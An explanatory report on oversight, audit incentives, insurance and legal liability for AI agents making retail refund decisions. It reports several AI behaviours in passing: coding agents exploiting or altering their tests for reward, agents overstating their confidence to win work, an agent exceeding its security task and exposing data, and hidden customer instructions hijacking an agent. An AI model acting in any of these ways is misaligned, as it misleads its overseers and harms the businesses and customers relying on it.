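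The economist Gary Becker (1968) applied this kind of calculation to crime. He argued that the right amount of enforcement depends on the cost of catching and convicting offenders, the kind of punishment they face, and how they respond. In his model, an offender compares the gain from a crime with the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. The retailer could therefore halve its checks and double the penalty without changing the contractor's incentive. This looks like a good deal for the retailer, since checks cost money and penalties bring it in.

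This approach has limits. Even a careful contractor makes mistakes. If 1% of its decisions are wrong, the staff will catch about 24 a month. At $833 each, the penalties will come to $20,000 a month, which the contractor will presumably add to its price. The penalty must also be much higher if skipped work is hard to detect. Suppose a skipped examination leads to a wrong refund only one time in ten, and the staff can tell it was skipped only when the refund is wrong. The chance of detection then falls to a tenth of what it was, and the penalty has to exceed $8,333.

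*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) derives the same ratio, the gain divided by the chance of detection, for insurance contracts. Cheating that brings a modest gain but is almost invisible can therefore require a larger penalty than cheating that brings a large gain but is easy to spot. As the chance of detection approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit. At some point the contractor cannot post a large enough deposit to cover it, and the only remedy is a better check.

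Another way to save on checks is to verify only some claims. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one side knows the facts unless somebody pays to verify them, and used this to help explain why so much lending takes the form of simple debt. A lender who receives the agreed payment doesn't need to examine the borrower's accounts, and pays for an investigation only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Similarly, the retailer can check only the customers who ask for their money back.

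### When the checker responds too

These calculations assume the retailer keeps checking 0.3% of decisions whatever happens. But if the penalty works, the staff will stop finding cut corners, and a manager may decide the checks are no longer worth the money. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Agarwal and colleagues use a version with two players, a "solver" who does the work and an "auditor" who may check it. Neither player has a best fixed choice. If the auditor always checks, the solver behaves, which makes checking pointless. If the auditor never checks, the solver cheats, which makes checking worthwhile. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which each player acts at random with these probabilities:

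share of honest work = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

rate of checking = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Here r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching bad work, r_audit is the cost of a check, and r_fp is the extra cost of checking good work. Ω is the solver's gain from cheating. The penalty, r_A − r_M, is the solver's reward for good work minus its reward for bad work that the auditor catches.

Suppose every cut corner costs the retailer $50, and checking good work costs nothing beyond the $5. With an 80% catch rate, checking a bad decision saves $40 on average, so the share of honest work is (40 − 5)/40, or 87.5%. The contractor cuts corners on the other 12.5%, the error rate at which checking a decision breaks even.

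| Penalty | Share of decisions checked | Share with cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| $833 | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| $5,000 | 0.05% | 12.5% |

A higher penalty lowers the rate of checking and leaves the rate of misconduct unchanged. If misconduct fell below 12.5%, each check would save less than $5, so the retailer would check less until cheating became profitable again. Cheaper checks do reduce misconduct in this model. If reading a decision cost $1 instead of $5, the contractor would cut corners on only 2.5% of decisions.

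The retailer can avoid the paradox by committing to a rate of checking in advance. If it promises in the contract to read 0.3% of decisions every month, whatever the staff find, then any penalty above $833 makes cutting corners unprofitable. It might also hire a separate auditor and pay them for each check. Agarwal and colleagues note that independent supervisors can make the commitment credible but may collude with the people they check.

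### What people do in the laboratory

Many field studies have failed to find less crime where punishments are higher, and the inspection game could explain why (Rauhut, 2009, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*). Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested this explanation in two experiments with 196 people in total (*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*).

Half the participants could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points and a victim lost 10. Inspecting cost 5 points and catching a thief earned 10. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. The table compares the theory with the middle half of the results across rounds, combining the ranges from the two experiments.

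| | Theory, low penalty | Observed, low penalty | Theory, high penalty | Observed, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who stole | 50% | 54–72% | 50% | 33–52% |
| People who inspected | 83% | 48–64% | 20% | 31–56% |

The higher penalty reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but by much less than expected. It also reduced theft, contrary to the theory, and this effect was stronger. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern in a simulation in which decisions were about half calculation and half chance. They conclude that punishment works because people are less strategic than the theory assumes.

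*Encouraging compliance* (2014) also found in an experiment that fines were effective. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) criticises the standard solution for assuming that players are perfectly rational and consciously randomise to leave their opponents indifferent between their options.

For the retailer, this suggests that a higher penalty would probably reduce corner-cutting and also lead its managers to check less. But the participants were playing for a few euros over 30 rounds. A firm with a million decisions a month has more money at stake and better data on how often the retailer checks, so it may behave more as the theory predicts.

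### Training two models against each other

Agarwal and colleagues also tried the game on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote a program for each task or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, then wrote a test meant to expose a fault, or let the program pass. Training rewarded or penalised each copy according to what both had done.

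With one fixed set of rewards, the auditor had less to gain from testing the solver's programs as the solver improved. Partway through training, it was declining to test them 99.7% of the time, and the remaining wrong programs went through unnoticed. The same problem arises when a manager cuts checks because they no longer find anything.

In the main run, software switched between eight sets of rewards and favoured those that had recently given the best results. The hallucination rate, which the researchers define as the share of attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The three comparison runs ended at about 60%, so the new method's rate was 52% lower than the best of them. On LiveCodeBench, a different set of programming problems, its rate was 32% lower than that of a run with simple fixed rewards (57% against 84%).

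Much of the improvement came from declining to answer, and on LiveCodeBench the model solved fewer problems overall than the one with simple fixed rewards. But it was fairly good at choosing which tasks to decline. When the researchers forced it to attempt the validation tasks it would have declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all the tasks. Without an auditor, rewarding a solver for declining worked much worse, because that model declined 97.5% of tasks.

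The experiment used a small model and only one training run for each method. Running code also shows whether it works, but there is no equivalent test for whether a jacket was torn on arrival, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to refunds.

### Checking large claims more often

The retailer's customers also respond to checks. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study "agents" who are people, not AI systems, and who might overstate a claim, such as applicants for welfare benefits or loans. In the paper, an organisation announces how often it will audit each size of claim, and people then decide what to claim.

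People entitled to a large payment have no reason to lie, while those entitled to less may claim more. There is a threshold below which everyone overclaims and above which everyone is honest. If a successful audit costs a liar pen(k) and the claim pays pay(k), the organisation can hold the average gain from lying down to u by auditing claims of size k with probability

(pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

Suppose customers have damage worth $10, $50 or $200, and anyone caught overclaiming must repay the refund and pay a fine. To keep everyone honest, lying must bring in no more than the $10 that any customer could claim honestly. The audit rates must then be slightly higher than those in the table.

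| Claim | With a $100 fine | With a $1,000 fine |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% |
| $50 | 27% | 4% |
| $200 | 63% | 16% |

The retailer never needs to audit the smallest claim, because nobody gains by falsely claiming the smallest amount. Larger penalties replace audits, as in Becker's calculation. Das and colleagues prove that raising the penalty or cutting the cost of an audit never leaves the organisation worse off. The inspection game gives a less favourable result because its auditor decides whether to check as it goes along, instead of committing to audit rates first as this organisation does.

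If an organisation can audit too few claims, everyone may end up lying. When few people lie, there are few large claims and the auditors can examine many of them. If everyone makes the largest claim, the same number of audits covers only a small share, and a liar is unlikely to be caught. With a $1,000 fine, the retailer would need the capacity to audit more than 12.5% of all claims to rule this out. If it could audit only 3,000 of a million claims, each liar it caught would have to lose more than $50,000, and no shop could collect that much over a jacket. For customers' claims, the retailer should therefore probably rely on cheaper verification, such as photographs and purchase records, rather than on fines.

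Das and colleagues also find cases in which the organisation should tolerate lying. If most people are entitled to the largest payment, paying everyone that amount can cost less than auditing them. Becker's argument has a similar consequence for crime. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics explains that because fighting crime is costly, the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss is above zero.

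Das and colleagues prove that an organisation gains no advantage by adjusting its audits after seeing the claims, as long as penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments. But their model assumes that every audit reveals the truth. If staff sometimes mistake an honest customer for a liar, large fines become much harder to justify.

### An AI agent does not pay fines

An AI agent has no money to lose, so the $833 penalty has to fall on someone who can change what the agent does, such as the contractor that operates it or the company that supplies the model. Kim (2026) similarly argues in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that AI safety needs oversight of the people and institutions that develop and deploy the systems, as well as work on the models. Courts and regulators may add their own penalties.

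The contractor can respond to a penalty by using a better model, adding a check or refusing difficult cases. A penalty won't help with errors that nobody knows how to avoid, and may just raise the contractor's price. A penalty from one retailer may also have little effect on a model supplier with thousands of customers.

Penalties can act on the model itself through training. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Penalties imposed after training stops don't have this effect. If the retailer finds an error in October, its agents will keep making it until somebody retrains the model, changes its instructions or replaces it.

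Some AI agents do respond to incentives without further training. In experiments in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents overstated their confidence when it affected which agent got the work. They overstated it much less when the scoring rules used audits and the agents had help calculating their payoffs. The retailer should therefore be careful about using agents' stated confidence to choose which refunds its staff read.

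### When the test is known

A contractor that knows which decisions the staff will read can do those properly and cut corners on the others. If it knew all 3,000 in advance, it would give up $6,000 in savings on those and still save $1,994,000 on the rest. The staff would find a very low error rate in the decisions they read.

This can happen without a leak. If the staff read only refunds above $200, the contractor can be careful with those and careless with smaller ones. If it has access to the retailer's automated checker, it can run its work through the checker first and fix only what the checker flags. The number of flags would fall, but the errors the checker misses would remain.

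AI models can learn to do this too. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which coding agents exploited or changed the tests for their programs when doing so earned a reward. If a test accepts a wrong program, training can teach the model to write more programs like it.

The retailer can announce the penalty and how many decisions it will read, since both help to deter cheating. But it should keep secret which decisions it will read, and these should include some small refunds and some that the checker passed. The reviewers need surprise checks as well. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the economist David Rahman showing that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. The wrong refunds the retailer plants to measure its reviewers' catch rate can also serve this purpose.

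## How do insurers price this risk, and what do they refuse to cover?

Some wrong refunds will go out however much the retailer checks. The retailer can bear that loss itself or pay an insurer to take on part of it. The insurer's price, called the premium, starts from the expected loss. To calculate this, the insurer multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. The premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses, the chance that its estimate is wrong, and the cost of keeping enough money available for a bad year.

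### What goes into a premium

Ordinary errors are easy to price. If 1% of decisions are wrong and each error costs $50, the expected loss is $0.50 per decision, or $6 million a year on 12 million decisions. But the retailer gains little by insuring such a predictable loss, because the premium would be about $6 million plus the insurer's expenses. Policyholders usually bear losses like this themselves through a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the insurer doesn't cover.

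Severe failures are much harder to price. If one decision in ten million causes a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $0.10 per decision, but at one in a million it is $1.00. Reading enough decisions to tell these two rates apart would cost millions of dollars, probably more than the insurance.

Suppose the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that the lower rate is right and a 20% chance that the higher one is. The expected loss is 0.8 × $0.10 + 0.2 × $1.00, or $0.28 per decision and $3.36 million a year. Since the 20% is a guess, the insurer sets its price as though it were 30%, which adds $0.09 per decision. It also wants to be able to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, which takes $19 million. The premium provides $4.44 million of that, and investors provide the rest in return for 10% a year. Expenses take 20% of the premium.

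| Part of the premium, in $ millions a year | Insurer knows the rate is one in ten million | Insurer is unsure | Insurer knows the rate is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.20 | 3.36 | 12.00 |
| Charge for uncertainty | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Cost of capital | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Expenses | 0.40 | 1.47 | 3.25 |
| Premium | 1.98 | 7.37 | 16.25 |

If an insurer cannot tell how safe a retailer's agents are, it charges nearly four times what it would if it knew they were the safer kind. A retailer with safe agents may therefore decide not to buy, while one that knows its agents are unreliable pays less than its risk warrants. This adverse selection pushes the price up further, because the firms that still want to buy are riskier than average.

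If the agents make three million decisions without a severe failure, and people would have noticed one, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise from 4:1 to about 60:1. The expected loss falls from $0.28 per decision to about $0.11. The insurer can then charge less the following year if the agents haven't changed, but it has to set its first price without this evidence.

### Pricing from scenarios

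*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes how an insurer can assess this risk when it has few past claims. The insurer should first list what the agents do, how many transactions they handle and what they are allowed to change. Next, it judges the controls, such as approval steps, logs and the ability to undo an action. It then lists the ways the agents could cause a loss and estimates the size of each loss from claims in similar kinds of insurance, such as cyber or product liability. Lastly, it maps which policyholders depend on the same models and suppliers.

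The insurer has to supply the probabilities because the method doesn't provide them. For a retailer that has limited refunds to $2.2 million a day, the library might include these three scenarios, with invented numbers.

| Scenario | How often | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters persuade the agents to pay false claims up to the daily limit | Once in 4 years | $2.2 million | $550,000 |
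| An agent sends the customer database to a stranger | Once in 50 years | $20 million | $400,000 |
| A faulty model update causes a weekend of wrong refunds | Once in 2 years | $500,000 | $250,000 |

The total is $1.2 million a year, the same as one severe failure in ten million decisions. If the database leak happens once in ten years instead of once in fifty, the total rises to $2.8 million. Nobody has the data to choose between those two figures, so underwriters (the people who decide whether to insure a risk and at what price) have to use their judgement.

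Insurers have often based their prices on a customer's revenue. Zhu argues that, for AI agents, revenue matters less than whether the agents can pay money, contact outsiders, change live systems or make important decisions about people. If the retailer's agents had no access to the full customer database, the second scenario would disappear and the expected loss would fall by a third, with no change in revenue. A much larger shop whose agents only draft replies for staff to send would face almost none of these losses.

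Using claims from other kinds of insurance to estimate the size of losses from AI agents is also risky. In cyber insurance, the largest part of a claim is commonly the business lost while systems are down, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An agent that overpays customers may cause a large loss without any systems going down.

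### How insurance can weaken care

Zhu also warns of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays for the damage. Suppose the retailer has one severe failure a month, always among its 20,000 high-stakes decisions. Reading those decisions costs $100,000 a month, and staff who notice 80% of errors save an average of $800,000 a month, so an uninsured retailer should pay for the reading. If a policy covers severe failures in full, the reading saves the retailer nothing, and a manager who looks only at costs will cancel it.

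The insurer can prevent this by making the retailer bear part of each loss. The reading is worth its cost to the retailer only if that share is above 12.5%. At 20%, it saves the retailer $160,000 a month, but at 10% it saves $80,000, which is less than the reading costs.

Insurers can also write precautions into the contract. One of Zhu's sample clauses requires documented human confirmation, or an equivalent control, for important payments, messages and code changes. An insurer can easily verify that someone approved each payment, but would find it much harder to tell whether they looked at it. Most people in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command, and those approvals would have satisfied a clause that required only human confirmation. An insurer would learn more by asking how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

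Another sample clause requires the policyholder to report changes that materially increase the risk, such as removing an approval step or letting the agents use new tools. A third makes payment depend on keeping the relevant logs and approval records where they are reasonably available, because it may be impossible to find the cause of a loss without them.

### One fault, many claims

Insurers have to consider the risk that many customers will fail together, as well as each customer's own risk, because firms' agents may share a model. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 100 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of claiming the full amount. The expected annual loss is $100,000 per policy in every row below, but the insurer has to keep far more money available if many of the firms depend on one supplier.

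| Where the risk comes from | Money needed to pay claims in 199 years out of 200 | Cost of capital per policy per year, at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults at each firm | $40 million | $30,000 |
| Faults at five suppliers, each serving 20 of the firms | $200 million | $190,000 |
| Faults at one supplier serving all the firms | $1 billion | $990,000 |

In the last row, the cost of holding capital is almost ten times the expected claims. The insurer can avoid this with an accumulation limit, which caps how much cover it sells to firms that depend on any one supplier. A limit of $200 million per supplier puts the insurer in the middle row, provided the suppliers' faults are independent. To apply the limit, the insurer has to know which model each customer's agents run on, including agents that came with office software.

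Ordinary business can also lead to many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI vision system that inspects products on a factory line. A single setup error could make it pass a whole defective run, leading to thousands of claims. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, describes a similar danger from cyberattacks that hit several organisations at once.

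Insurers can pass on some of this risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. In a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and pays the same share of the claims. At 50%, a $200 million loss costs the insurer $100 million. In excess-of-loss cover, the reinsurer pays only the part of a loss above a set amount, such as the part between $50 million and $200 million. Until insurers have more past claims to learn from, Zhu recommends combining quota shares with cover for years when total claims are unusually high. But reinsurers have their own accumulation problem, because they cover many insurers whose customers may all use the same model.

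### What standard policies exclude

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, which meant they might cover losses it caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered they were covering hacking losses under ordinary policies without having priced the risk. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

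In the United States, many insurers base their general liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk. These policies pay when other people claim against a business for injuries, damaged property or harms such as defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO has offered insurers since January 2026. For claims arising out of generative AI, CG 40 47 excludes all of these harms, CG 40 48 excludes only defamation and similar harms, and CG 35 08 excludes injuries and damage from products and finished work.

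The exclusion defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-based learning system trained on data that can "create content or responses" (quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). This would include practically any agent built on a language model. The phrase "arising out of" may also be interpreted broadly. If a builder used AI for a single cost estimate, the exclusion might apply to a later claim about the project, according to the head of research at Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace.

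These exclusions change almost nothing for refunds, because general liability insurance never covered money that the retailer paid out by mistake. They would matter if an agent told a customer that a recalled heater was safe and the heater then burned down a house.

It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO exclusions or their own versions (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Trades Coverage counted 4,078 records of such filings up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (reported in Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). But a filing only allows an insurer to use the wording in a particular state, and one insurer can account for many records. In July, a Verisk vice-president who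 helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Some insurers have gone further. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone, which applies to several kinds of policy, including those that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Other exclusions are hard to interpret. One from Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence" (Reuters, 2025). As of July 2026, no leading court case had settled how to read the new clauses.

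The industry is divided over how broadly to exclude AI. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A colleague argued that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Chubb has filed exclusions, but it tells risk managers to treat AI as a multiplier of existing insured risks rather than as a separate category. Some British insurers are adding wording that explicitly includes AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

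### Losses without a hacker

Cyber insurance seems better suited to losses caused by agents, but most policies pay only if there has been a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data. Claims Journal describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through other systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a loss, but there was no hacker, and the agent had permission to be on the network. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) says payment could depend on how the policy defines terms such as "unauthorized access" and "security failure".

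In August 2026, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies because of AI agents. Claims Journal reports that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some in the industry were discussing exclusions for failures of a single model or platform that hit many firms at once, which is the accumulation problem, and for losses caused when an agent works as designed and makes an expensive decision.

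The second possible exclusion would affect the retailer more often. If a thief steals an agent's password and uses it to pay himself, an ordinary cyber policy may well cover the loss. If a customer hides instructions in a message and the agent obeys them, the insurer may argue that nobody broke in. Under Zhu's sample wording, the insurer could not refuse the claim solely because there was no unauthorised network access. If the agent simply misreads the refund policy, there is no security event.

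### Policies written for AI

Several companies, including Armilla, Munich Re, Corgi and Embroker, now sell separate AI liability insurance. In November 2026, the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, gives inaccurate or unsafe output, or is manipulated. It can cover both the business's own losses and claims by others.

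In one of Cowbell's examples, which is close to the refund case, an agent that pays suppliers misreads which invoices have been approved and sends duplicate payments and payments for cancelled orders. One supplier then goes bankrupt, so the business can't get all of its money back. In another, an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps launching more agents, running up a large computing bill while sending customers wrong quotes.

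Whether an insurer pays can depend on the policy's exact wording. Cowbell's cover for lost payments applies to losses linked to manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. If an agent approved a refund within its authority but misjudged the photograph, the loss might fit none of those categories. The definition of an incident also affects the payout. Suppose a software fault causes 5,000 wrong refunds of $50 each, and the retailer's policy has a $100,000 deductible for each incident. The insurer pays $150,000 if the fault counts as one incident, but nothing if each refund counts separately.

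| What happens to the retailer | Cover that might respond | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password to pay himself | Cyber | Whether the policy includes stolen funds |
| A customer's hidden instructions make an agent pay | Cyber or AI liability | Whether anyone gained unauthorised access |
| An agent misjudges thousands of photographs | AI liability | Whether a control failed, and how many incidents occurred |
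| An agent's bad safety advice leads to a fire | General or AI liability | Whether an AI exclusion applies |

Some losses have several causes. If a thief steals a password and an agent then exceeds its payment limit, the cyber insurer and the AI insurer may each say that the other should pay. Chaucer and Armilla offer a package called Vanguard AI that sets out in advance how to divide such a loss. It also has a separate overall limit for AI losses, so that they don't use up the cyber cover. Zhu considers it the clearest public answer and expects several kinds of policy to coexist. The Geneva Association, an insurers' group, concluded in a report quoted by IT Brew (2025) that it was too early to say whether existing or separate policies would dominate.

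Little pricing information is public. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing a report by The Information, gives limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. It doesn't match premiums to limits, so readers cannot calculate the price per dollar of cover. Bacudo's article on Cowbell gives neither limits nor prices.

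Even the top of that range, $300,000, would be a low premium for the retailer. After expenses of 20%, it leaves $240,000 for claims, or $0.02 per decision. If the policy covered every severe failure, the insurer would lose money unless fewer than one in 50 million decisions failed severely. The insurer's customers presumably have much less at stake than this retailer, or their policies exclude much of the risk.

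Figures on paid claims are even harder to find. Doyle spoke of "very limited claim activity to date", and Zhu notes that no mature, standardised dataset on agent losses exists. There may be few claims because agents are safe, because they have only recently started doing risky work, or because their losses are being recorded as ordinary cyber or fraud claims. To find out, insurers would have to record when an AI agent contributed to a claim, as Zhu recommends.

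Many of the people who say that businesses have lost cover also sell something to replace it. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up offering AI liability insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would immediately adopt ISO's exclusions. Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Erin Kenneally, who says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, founded a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Trades Coverage also sells insurance. These sellers may still be right, and the filings are real. But a retailer should compare the exclusions in its own policies with the losses its agents could cause before buying more cover.

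### Guarantees that pay on a measurement

Another kind of policy pays when a model misses an agreed target, so nobody has to prove negligence or trace a particular loss. Munich Re's aiSure, which the insurer Mosaic also offers, works this way. It suits models whose results are easy to measure, such as those that detect fraud or assess credit.

Suppose a guarantee pays the retailer $100,000 for any month in which a random sample shows an error rate above 1.5%. With a sample of 3,000, agents whose true error rate is 1% would trigger a payment in less than 1% of months, and agents whose true rate is 2% would trigger one in about 97%. With a sample of 300, agents at 1% would trigger a payment in 18% of months, and agents at 2% would fail to trigger one in 28%. The retailer can therefore be paid because of an unlucky sample, or get nothing when the agents have actually become worse.

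It also matters how carefully the reviewers read. The retailer's own staff have a reason to find errors, while the supplier's staff would have a reason to miss them. Zhu says the measurements must be independent and hard to manipulate.

Even if the error rate were measured perfectly, a guarantee based on it wouldn't protect against severe failures. One $1 million mistake among a million decisions hardly changes the error rate, so the guarantee would pay nothing for it. This mismatch between the payment and the actual loss is usually called basis risk.

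### What a certificate tells an underwriter

Cowbell's underwriters consider how well a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them. An independent audit of those controls is more convincing than the business's own description. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, one of the first standards designed for agents.

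AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that accredited auditors collect evidence and write reports each year, while AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests are useful because an agent can change a lot in a year. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its certificate allowed "leading insurers" to offer AI-specific cover for the first time, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

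Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, sees several weaknesses in AIUC-1. It doesn't define an AI agent, so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A retailer might certify the agent that answers questions but not the one that pays refunds. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

AIUC's roles could also conflict, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That does give AIUC an incentive to be strict, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the risk it keeps rather than passes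 to other insurers.

For pricing, a certificate is better evidence of how well controls work than of how often rare failures happen. The premium depends on whether severe failures happen once in a million decisions or once in ten million, and even 5,000 simulated attacks without a mistake are too few to tell. Those tests could still show that the payment system enforces its limits by every route the testers tried, which is a good reason to lower the estimated loss in one scenario.

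Zeltser cites no figures on whether certified agents cause fewer losses, and the standard is so new that there has been little time to collect any. If 2% of uncertified firms and 1% of certified ones made a claim each year, a study would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Careful firms may also be more likely to seek a certificate, so the certified group might have had fewer losses even without it.

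### Will insurers make agents safer?

The optimistic view is that insurers can get firms to control their agents better, because insurers lose money when agents fail, see claims from many firms, and can charge less for good controls. In the premium example, a retailer that convinced the insurer of the lower failure rate would save $5.4 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of testing. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand" in giving businesses the confidence to adopt AI.

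Insurance may not make AI agents safer, for several reasons. An insurer can reward only the precautions it can observe, so it may reward paperwork rather than safety. An insurer that excludes the worst failures saves no money by preventing them, and one that demands expensive precautions may lose customers to a less strict competitor. Insurers also need claims to learn which precautions work, and so far there have been few.

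Cyber insurance is evidence that insurers can learn to sell cover for a new risk, but not that they make their customers safer. Zhu points out that cyber insurers developed scenarios, accumulation limits and reinsurance before they had long records of claims, and expects insurance for agents to develop in the same way. Zhu also cites research by Romanosky and colleagues, which found that the effect on customers' safety depends on the policy's wording, its exclusions and how the insurer sets the price. Badly designed cover may just move poorly understood losses from one company to another.

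Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, is a discouraging example. Many cyber insurers raised their prices and began to require basic protections, such as a second step at login, only after a sharp rise in ransomware claims around 2020 had caused heavy losses. The BIS says ransomware is now the leading source of cyber losses, although losses might have been even higher without the insurers' requirements. Kenneally warned in 2025 that insurers could repeat their ransomware mistakes with AI, and she says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their existing requirements and will have to find out which precautions work for agents.

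## Who pays when an unchecked action causes harm?

A customer asks the retailer for an $80 refund on a heater that smells of burning. The retailer's AI agent misreads the model number, refuses the refund and replies that the heater is safe to use, although its maker has recalled it. That night the heater starts a fire that does $1 million of damage to her house. The maker has since gone bankrupt, so she seeks compensation from the retailer, the software company that built the agent, and the supplier of the model it runs on.

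So far the retailer has borne the $1 million loss, but here the customer bears it unless the law shifts it to someone else. If the law leaves the loss with her, the retailer has as little reason to review high-stakes decisions as it would if an insurer covered the whole loss.

### Negligence, strict liability and indemnity

Under negligence, the customer has to show that the retailer didn't take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand set out one test of reasonable care, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A retailer that didn't review its high-stakes decisions would probably fail this test, since spending $5 on a review prevents $400 of expected harm. It would pass if it didn't review a routine jacket claim, where the same $5 prevents only $0.40.

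If a reviewer read the decision but missed the mistake, a court might find that the retailer had been careful enough, and the customer would bear the loss. Negligence law, like an insurer's approval clause, therefore gives the retailer more reason to show that someone approved a decision than to make sure they checked it closely.

Under strict liability, the retailer pays for the harm however careful it was. Suppose there are ten severe failures a month and reviewers stop eight. A second reading of the high-stakes decisions costs $100,000 and stops one more failure, which prevents $1 million in harm. A strictly liable retailer gains by paying for the second reading. Under negligence, the retailer gains only if a court might call a single reading careless. Strict liability also gives the retailer a reason to take agents off tasks that remain dangerous even with good checks.

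An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover somebody else's loss. If the software company promises to reimburse the retailer, the customer can still sue the retailer, but the software company ends up paying. That company then has more reason to improve the agent, and the retailer has less reason to read the agent's decisions.

### What courts have decided

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

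In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over what its chatbot told a customer. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

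The airline lost partly because it produced so little evidence. It didn't explain how its chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on, and the tribunal held the missing evidence on fares against it. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better, because the tribunal based its decision on the airline's lack of reasonable care. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing about C$800. Few customers would do that for $50, so lawsuits probably give the retailer little reason to prevent ordinary errors.

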